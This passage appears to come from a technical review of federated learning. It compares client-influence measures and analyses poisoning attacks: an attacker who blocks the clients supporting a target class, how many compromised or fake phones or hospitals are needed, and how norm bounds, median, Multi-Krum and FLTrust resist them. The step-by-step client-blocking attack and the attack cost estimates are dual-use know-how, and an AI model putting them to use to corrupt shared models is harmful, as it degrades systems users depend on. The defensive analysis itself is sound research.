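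These tests used only five clients, and Ukaye and colleagues exclude clients that actively try to corrupt the model. CELM can distinguish clients with rare knowledge from clients with none, but a confident local model may have learned something false. An attacker with strong but false evidence about a rare class could perhaps receive a high weight.

Influence also depends on which client is affected. In *Influence-Oriented Personalized Federated Learning*, each client tests the leave-one-out models on its own data to measure how much every client influences it. With five clients, this gives a table of 25 numbers, including each client's influence on itself. In an experiment with digits from five sources, the client with photographs of house numbers and the client with computer-generated digits influenced each other more than they influenced the rest, apparently because the fonts were similar.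 The table was not always symmetric, so one client could influence another more than it was influenced in return. The differences were small in the first rounds and grew clearer later.

The method can also leave out a client's contribution to one class at a time. Two clients may agree about the digits 0 and 8 but disagree about 7, which some people write with a stroke through it. Each client then builds its own model, giving more weight to the clients and classes that help it. Average accuracy over the five sources was 85.5%, compared with 82.9% for FedAvg.

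A pairwise table of this kind shows the influence of client A on client C, but not the joint influence of A and B, which is what would happen to C if both left. If A and B hold the same data, B still supplies it when A leaves, so both can have low entries throughout the table.

### False influence from randomness

Fed-Influence compares runs that start from the same model, because a difference in random starting values would look like influence. Other random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, can still make the runs differ.

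Wang and Jia measured the problem for single training images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and valued the images five times, changing only the random seed. The average correlation between the rankings from two runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Fewer than 10% of the images in the top part of the ranking stayed there in all five runs, whether the cutoff was the top few per cent or the top half. The values of five deliberately mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those of correctly labelled ones.

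A whole client usually has more effect than one image, so its scores should be less noisy, but this helps little when the client is one phone among millions. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and none of 100 clients has any effect. If the operator retrains once without each client, the best of the 100 models will typically be about 1.25 points above their average by chance, and the client missing from it will look harmful. To detect a real effect of 0.1 points at twice the standard error, the operator would need about 200 runs with the client and 200 without it. Using the same random seed with and without the client can reduce the noise, but small differences early in training may still grow.

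Using the Banzhaf value can also help. It gives every group the same weight, whereas leave-one-out relies on a single comparison. Wang and Jia prove that, among a family of scores that includes leave-one-out and the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most error in measured performance before two clearly different items can swap ranks. In the three-client case, it again gives 25, 25 and 40.

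In *FedRandom*, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) averaged a client's Shapley scores over 30 federated learning runs. In each round, the server picked one of five averaging rules at random. They compared this with averaging over eight runs that each used a different fixed rule. Across 324 scenarios, the random method's scores had less spread in 94% and were closer to the assumed correct answer in 85%. The comparison somewhat favours the random method, because the eight fixed rules include Krum and others that can produce systematically different scores, while the five rules used at random had done best in earlier tests.

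The assumed correct answer was each client's share of the data. If A, B and C held equally large datasets, each would get 30 of the 90 points by that standard. The Shapley value gives them 25, 25 and 40, and leave-one-out gives them 0, 0 and 40. More runs would make these estimates more precise, but they would still disagree, and A's leave-one-out score would still be zero.

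## Which clients an attacker would need, and how many

Client A's leave-one-out score of zero means that the other clients can make up for its missing data, but A could still do harm if an attacker took it over. The score is a measured influence, the change that a client's actual behaviour made to the model. An attacker cares more about possible influence, the most that a client could change the model under the server's rules.

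Measured influence scores are useful for assessing some attacks. In general, though, an attacker may not need to control a client with a high score, and a client with a low score may still need protection.

### What a client did and what it could do

Without a norm bound, any client that the server selects can change the model by any amount, whatever its influence score. In the ten-client example, suppose x has settled at 1 and an attacker wants it to be 100 after the next round. The attacker can upload a local model of 995.5 from the odd client or 990.5 from an ordinary one. Either upload works equally well, even though the odd client's Fed-Influence on parameters (FIP) is nine times as large as an ordinary client's.

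Suppose the server limits each update to a length of 5, which is just enough for the honest clients to train as before. Any client can then move x by at most 0.5 per round. If an attacker controls one client throughout training and always sends the longest permitted update in the same direction, x settles at one of the following values.

| Client the attacker controls | FIP when honest | Lowest x | Highest x |
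|---|---|---|---|
| The odd client | −1 | −1.11 | 1.11 |
| An ordinary client | +0.11 | 0 | 2.22 |

Both ranges are 2.22 wide, so the two clients have the same possible influence in this sense, but they are useful for different attacks. An attacker who wants a high x gains more by taking over an ordinary client, because the odd one already pushes x up almost as hard as the bound allows. An attacker who wants a low x gains more by taking over the odd client, because it is the only one pushing x up. The best client to compromise may therefore be one whose updates would otherwise have worked against the attack.

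A norm bound of M limits how far a client can directly move the model in each round to the client's share times M. Over a whole run, the limit therefore depends only on the share and the number of rounds, not on the client's past score. A phone that takes part in two rounds of 6,500 equal clients can directly move the model by at most about 0.0003 · M. If the phone is often available when few others are, the server may select it ten times, which would make the limit five times as high.

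For data poisoning, the size of the client's dataset also matters. A larger dataset gives the client more weight under plain FedAvg. It also means more local steps, so the update tends to be longer even if all clients are weighted equally.

Shejwalkar and colleagues used these longer updates in a handwriting experiment by giving each data poisoner 20,000 examples, while an honest client held about 20. With batches of 10 and five passes through the data, an honest client took about 10 steps per round and a poisoner 10,000. The researchers doubt that a phone could do so much work in one round and suggest that a poisoner's dataset could realistically be at most 100 times the average size. They also recommend that servers limit how much data each client can use. This reduced the damage from data poisoning in their tests, though the remaining damage under plain averaging varied by dataset.

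### Attackers who silence clients

An attacker can also harm a model by stopping honest clients' updates from reaching the server, which doesn't require controlling those clients. Measured influence is the right measure for this kind of attack, because blocking a client removes its contribution, just as the leave-one-out comparison does.

Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who controls part of the network, such as a router, and wants the model to fail on one class of inputs. A government could use such an attack to make a keyboard worse at a minority language, for example. The attacker needs some examples of the target class and a copy of the global model from each round, which it can get by joining as a client. It then proceeds as follows:

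1. In each round, it measures the loss on the target class before and after the server updates the model.
2. It credits the difference to every client that took part in the round. If the traffic is unencrypted, it can instead test each client's local model separately.
3. It averages each client's results over all the rounds in which the client took part.
4. After a number of rounds, it starts blocking the updates of the clients with the highest averages.

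The most striking results come from DBPedia, a collection of short texts in 14 categories. Only 15 of the 60 clients held texts from the target category. The attacker blocked 5 clients. Training ran for 300 rounds, and the server selected 10 clients in each round. The table gives the accuracy on the target category, averaged over four runs.

| What the attacker and server could see | No attack | 5 clients blocked | 5 blocked, with the server's defence |
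|---|---|---|---|
| Both saw individual updates (unencrypted traffic) | 87% | 17% | 96% |
| Only the server saw individual updates (encrypted traffic) | 87% | 22% | 97% |
| Neither saw individual updates (secure aggregation) | 87% | 32% | 96% |

The attacker had the same information in the last two rows, so the gap between 22% and 32% is probably chance variation between runs. Accuracy over all categories fell only from 96% to 91% or 92%, which an operator might not notice.

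Blocking five of the fifteen supporting clients reduced the average number of supporting clients per round only from 2.5 to about 1.7, but accuracy on the category collapsed. Together, the five therefore had far more influence than their share of the supporting clients would suggest. The effect also depended heavily on which clients were blocked. In a separate set of 200-round runs, accuracy on the target category was 53% without an attack, 54% when five clients were blocked at random, and 6% when the attacker chose the five using encrypted traffic.

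The server's defence uses the same scores for the opposite purpose. It identifies the clients that most reduce the loss on the target class and doubles their chance of selection. If it favours 15 of the 60 clients, they fill half the places in each round instead of a quarter. That is how accuracy could end up higher than before the attack. But the server has to know which class to protect and needs its own examples of that class.

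This defence also gives clients that are measured as influential more rounds in which to change the model. A malicious client could behave well until the server began to favour it, then poison the model in twice as many rounds as it otherwise could. Severi and colleagues did not test this strategy, but they combined blocking with five malicious clients that sent scaled-up updates. Accuracy on the target category fell to 0%. Favouring the useful clients alone raised it to only 3%, and a norm bound alone left it at 0%, but the two together raised it to 94%. These figures are for unencrypted traffic.

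Encryption makes the supporting clients harder to find. On DBPedia, the attacker identified all 15 within 20 rounds when traffic was unencrypted, but with encrypted traffic it had found only 9 by then and about 12 after 70 rounds. A round with no supporting clients gives the clearest evidence because it rules out every client that took part, but only about 4% of rounds are like this when 15 of the 60 clients are supporters.

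The attack was much weaker on handwritten digits, where 15 of 100 clients held the target digit. After 70 rounds of encrypted traffic, the attacker had correctly identified only 7 of them. Blocking five clients lowered accuracy on that digit from 80% to 78%, and blocking fifteen lowered it to 71%. With unencrypted traffic, blocking fifteen lowered it to 2%. Severi and colleagues suggest that DBPedia's categories are more distinct, so the model gets somewhat worse at recognizing one whenever the clients holding examples of it are absent, and the loss rises enough for the attacker to notice.

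The scores are less useful against a network of millions of phones. If a phone takes part only twice, the attacker has almost nothing to average, and the phone may never take part again after the attacker identifies it. An attacker who wants to suppress a regional language could block traffic from that region without scoring any clients.

### From one phone to a hundred thousand

The number of clients an attacker needs to poison updates depends on the server's defences and on how long the attacker can wait for the server to select one of its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research assumes far too many malicious clients. They estimate that an attacker could realistically reach at most about 0.1% of phones for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each phone and keeping control of it.

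They tested untargeted attacks at these levels under plain averaging. They mainly used FEMNIST, the handwritten-character dataset, divided among 34,000 simulated clients. The server selected 50 clients per round for 500 rounds. Without an attack, the model reached 83.4% accuracy. Data poisoning by 0.1% of the clients, or 34 of them, reduced accuracy to 81.4%. Model poisoning by 0.01%, or three or four clients, reduced it to 73.4%.

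These numbers are uncertain because they come from the paper's introduction, and its results section gives different ones. There, accuracy drops by about 5 points for the data poisoners and only about 2 for the model poisoners. The paper also reports modest losses on two other datasets, but its default set-ups there had 1,000 and 5,000 clients. Since 0.01% of either is less than one client, it is hard to know what those results represent.

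The accuracy measure matters even more, because the researchers recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. At 0.01%, the server selects a malicious client in about one round in 200, so the chance of this happening at least once in the 500 rounds is about 92%. According to the paper, a single model poisoner stops all further learning under plain averaging as soon as the server selects it. The 73.4% is therefore probably close to what the model had achieved before the server first selected a malicious client. An operator who noticed the collapse could go back to that earlier model, but one who kept only the latest version would usually be left with a useless model.

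Shejwalkar and colleagues present their findings as contradicting the claim that one client is enough to ruin plain averaging, but the disagreement is mostly about the threat model. In the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, every client contributes to every step, so the attacker never has to wait to be selected. In a phone network, the attacker needs enough phones that the server is likely to select at least one, and the model trains normally until it does.

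An attacker can need only a small number of phones to make it likely that at least one is selected for training. Suppose an app has a billion users and the server selects 6,500 phones at random in each of 3,000 rounds. Each phone then has about a 2% chance of ever taking part. The table compares the number of phones the attacker would need with the percentages used in research.

| Quantity | Phones in a billion-user app |
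|---|---|
| Enough for a 95% chance that the server selects at least one | about 150 |
| 0.01% (model poisoning in the FEMNIST test) | 100,000 |
| 0.1% (data poisoning in the FEMNIST test) | 1 million |
| 1% | 10 million |
| 25% (the upper end for much earlier research on attacks) | 250 million |

An attacker needs fewer phones when the population is smaller. About 24% of the devices available during the Japanese keyboard run contributed to it, so eleven randomly chosen devices would have had a 95% chance of including at least one contributor.

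A few hundred phones would therefore be a serious threat to a server that used plain averaging without limits. With a norm bound, the same phones could hardly move the model. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, norm bounds and two more complicated rules kept the accuracy loss to 1 point or less when the share of malicious clients was at levels they consider realistic, and below 1 point in most settings even when the share was 1%. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients acting as model poisoners, accuracy under a norm bound fell by less than 5 points. In an app with a billion users, 0.1% would be a million compromised phones.

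All of these attacks were untargeted, so the tests do not show how many clients a backdoor would need. The repeated attack described earlier, on a norm-bounded image model, needed about 2 of 100 clients. That percentage does not carry over directly to a population of a billion, because the opposition from honest clients would be different.

Cost is the main reason to expect an attacker to control only a small percentage of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25, so 100,000 would cost $2.5 million, excluding software development. Renting access to infected phones might cost less, but the attacker would also have to avoid malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much control over people's phones could probably make more money by stealing the owners' passwords. An insider at the app's developer could reach a much larger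 share of the phones, but could probably tamper with the server as well.

These arguments are stronger for criminals who want money than for a government that wants to influence a widely used model and has other reasons to keep access to many phones.

### Fake clients

An attacker may not need to break into any phones if the server lets new clients join without checking that they are real. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the cost and effect of three kinds of attack. In the first, all malicious clients are fakes with no real data. In the second, all are genuine clients that the attacker has taken over. In the third, a hybrid, the attacker takes over a few genuine clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses it to make synthetic data for many fakes.

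If an attacker can buy control of an infected device for $1, but only one device in a hundred has the target app and its data, a fake client costs $1 and a genuine one $100. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original clients, 25 selected per round, and an attacker who controls 10% of the total.

| Server's rule | No attack | 112 fakes ($112) | 1 genuine client and 110 fakes ($111) | 100 genuine clients ($10,000) |
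|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76.1% | 49.0% | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| Norm bound of 0.5 | 78.9% | 52.5% | 49.5% | 41.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.4% | 82.1% | 48.2% | 34.2% |

Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several selected updates instead of adopting just one. In these tests, it had an unrealistic advantage because the server was given the exact number of malicious clients in each round.

Under median aggregation, the hybrid attack did almost as much damage as the attack with 100 genuine clients, at about a ninetieth of the cost. The attacker seems to have needed realistic data more than real devices. Even the data did not have to be very good, since the one genuine client in the hybrid attack had no images from three of the ten classes and only one of an aeroplane. This is further evidence that an attacker does not need to find a particularly influential client, at least for untargeted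 attacks.

The generator did make the attack stronger, however. When the attacker had five genuine clients and copied their images to the fake ones, accuracy under the median fell only to 65.1%, compared with 33.5% when the attacker used synthetic images from the generator. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that the updates from copied data were too similar to help the attacker work out which updates would get past the server's rule.

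The norm-bound results show a weakness in using the same limit throughout training. Honest updates became shorter as the model converged, eventually falling well below the bound. The malicious clients kept sending updates of the maximum length, so each had more effect than an honest client, especially after about round 1,500 of 2,000. A looser bound made this much worse. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 2.0 increased accuracy without an attack to 83.7%, but 100 compromised clients then reduced it to 10%, no better than guessing. The operator could lower the bound as honest updates shrink, but would need a reliable way to measure the length of honest updates.

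The damage also depended on the task. On FEMNIST, with 3,400 original clients and median aggregation, an attack in which 10% of the clients were fake lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, and a hybrid attack with four genuine clients lowered it by 4.7 points.

Mozaffari and colleagues did not test plain averaging, on the grounds that a single malicious client is known to be enough for an attack. Their prices are assumptions, and their low totals depend heavily on the small number of clients. To make up 10% of an app with a billion genuine users, an attacker would need about 111 million fakes, which would cost $111 million at the same price of $1 each. The server would also have to accept them. The researchers think that large services such as Gboard and Siri are well protected against fake clients, and that apps built on less secure third-party software are more exposed.

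### When a larger fraction is malicious

Recent research still tests much larger fractions than 0.1%. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested an untargeted attack in which the malicious clients never communicate with one another. They ran it on image and other classifiers, and in most tests 20% of the clients were malicious. The table gives accuracy without and with the attack for two groups about the size of a large network of organisations.

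| Server's rule | Fashion-MNIST, 8 of 40 clients malicious | CIFAR-10, 10 of 50 clients malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.0% → 29.7% | 86.5% → 10.0% |
| Median | 84.4% → 66.1% | 82.4% → 56.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.3% → 74.4% | 81.6% → 59.6% |
| FLTrust | 83.3% → 81.5% | 80.2% → 71.4% |

FLTrust compares clients' updates with one that the server computes from its own small dataset. It was the most reliable defence in these experiments, even with 30% malicious clients, but it depends on that dataset being representative. In one test, the model's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when some classes were heavily over-represented in the server's data.

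Mouri and colleagues also varied the fraction of malicious clients from 1% to 30% on handwritten digits. Their attack defeated five of the defences at 5%, while they report that older attacks needed about 20% to be as effective. For servers without trusted data, they recommend Multi-Krum as long as fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious. In a further test with 50,000 clients, 500 selected per round and 20% malicious, their attack again did more damage than the other attacks in nearly all cases.

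*XFED* explicitly rejects the conclusion that plain averaging is good enough for real systems. But its experiments do not settle the dispute, because even the smallest fraction of malicious clients it tests, 1%, is a hundred times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. The two papers also measure accuracy differently. *XFED* averages accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, which captures a late collapse that the best accuracy in any round would hide.

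Researchers disagree about how many phones an attacker could infect. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could spread to a significant proportion of clients because each infected phone would work on its own, with no central control for the attacker to maintain or for defenders to detect. This removes one difficulty of a large attack, but the malware would still have to get onto the phones and stay there. In an app with a billion users, 5% is 50 million phones and 20% is 200 million.

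*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence on three kinds of language model, each trained from scratch with 200 clients. Between 0% and 40% of the clients trained the model to predict wrong words. At 40%, the defence gave a lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) than any of six alternatives for all three models, by up to 18.6%. This held whether the clients' data were similar or different.

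Such a comparison helps an operator choose a defence for a system under heavy attack, but it doesn't show the smallest number of clients that could cause serious harm. The experiment also excludes several of the attackers discussed above, because it assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, that nobody creates fake identities or returns under a new one, and that malicious clients don't deliberately imitate the honest updates that the defence looks for. Eighty malicious clients out of 200 might be plausible in an open network, but the same fraction of a billion phones would be 400 million.

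### One of ten hospitals

A malicious share as small as 0.01% is impossible in a group of ten organisations, where a single malicious client is already 10%. The table compares one phone with one hospital. The phone is one of a billion, from which the server selects 6,500 at random in each of 3,000 rounds. The hospital is one of ten with equal datasets and takes part in every round.

| | One phone | One hospital |
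|---|---|---|
| Expected number of rounds in the run | 0.02 | 3,000 |
| Share of the average when selected | 0.015% | 10% |
| Scaling factor for full replacement without a norm bound | 6,500 | 10 |
| Furthest direct move in one round with a norm bound of M | 0.00015 · M | 0.1 · M |
| Clients needed for 10% of the average weight | 100 million | 1 |

In the earlier comparison of phones and hospitals, a norm bound makes the phone nearly harmless but restrains the hospital much less. If the bound M is twice the length of an ordinary update and the other hospitals' updates don't counteract the attacker's, one of ten hospitals can move the shared model to its own in five rounds.

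Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical in these systems because contracts bind the participants, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would have to stay inside an organisation's systems for a long time. They point out that ordinary data breaches are usually brief and steal information without altering the infrastructure. These are good reasons to think an attack on a given hospital is unlikely. But if the server uses plain averaging, the attacker may need to control the upload in only one round, ideally the last before the operator releases the model. A long stay is necessary only if the server limits the size of updates or the attacker wants to keep restoring a backdoor.

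The researchers tested data poisoning in this setting, with false data supplied by the organisations' own users, such as a bank's customers. The effect on accuracy was negligible even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. This is reassuring for larger networks but may not apply to small ones. In the researchers' example of 50 organisations with 50 users each, 50 malicious users could take over all the data of one organisation, which would then contribute 2% of the average. With only ten organisations, it would contribute 10%.

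Hospitals rarely have equal datasets, and FedAvg gives more weight to those with more data, which affects which of them an attacker would want to control. Suppose one hospital has 5,500 patients and nine others have 500 each. The large hospital has 55% of the weight in the average and each small one has 5%, so if all updates have the same norm bound, the large hospital can move the model eleven times as far in a round as a small one can. It is still the most useful one to compromise even if its patients are so typical that leaving them out would hardly change the model. An attacker who could only block a hospital's connection might instead choose a small one that treated most of the patients with a rare disease, if the aim was to make the model fail on that disease.
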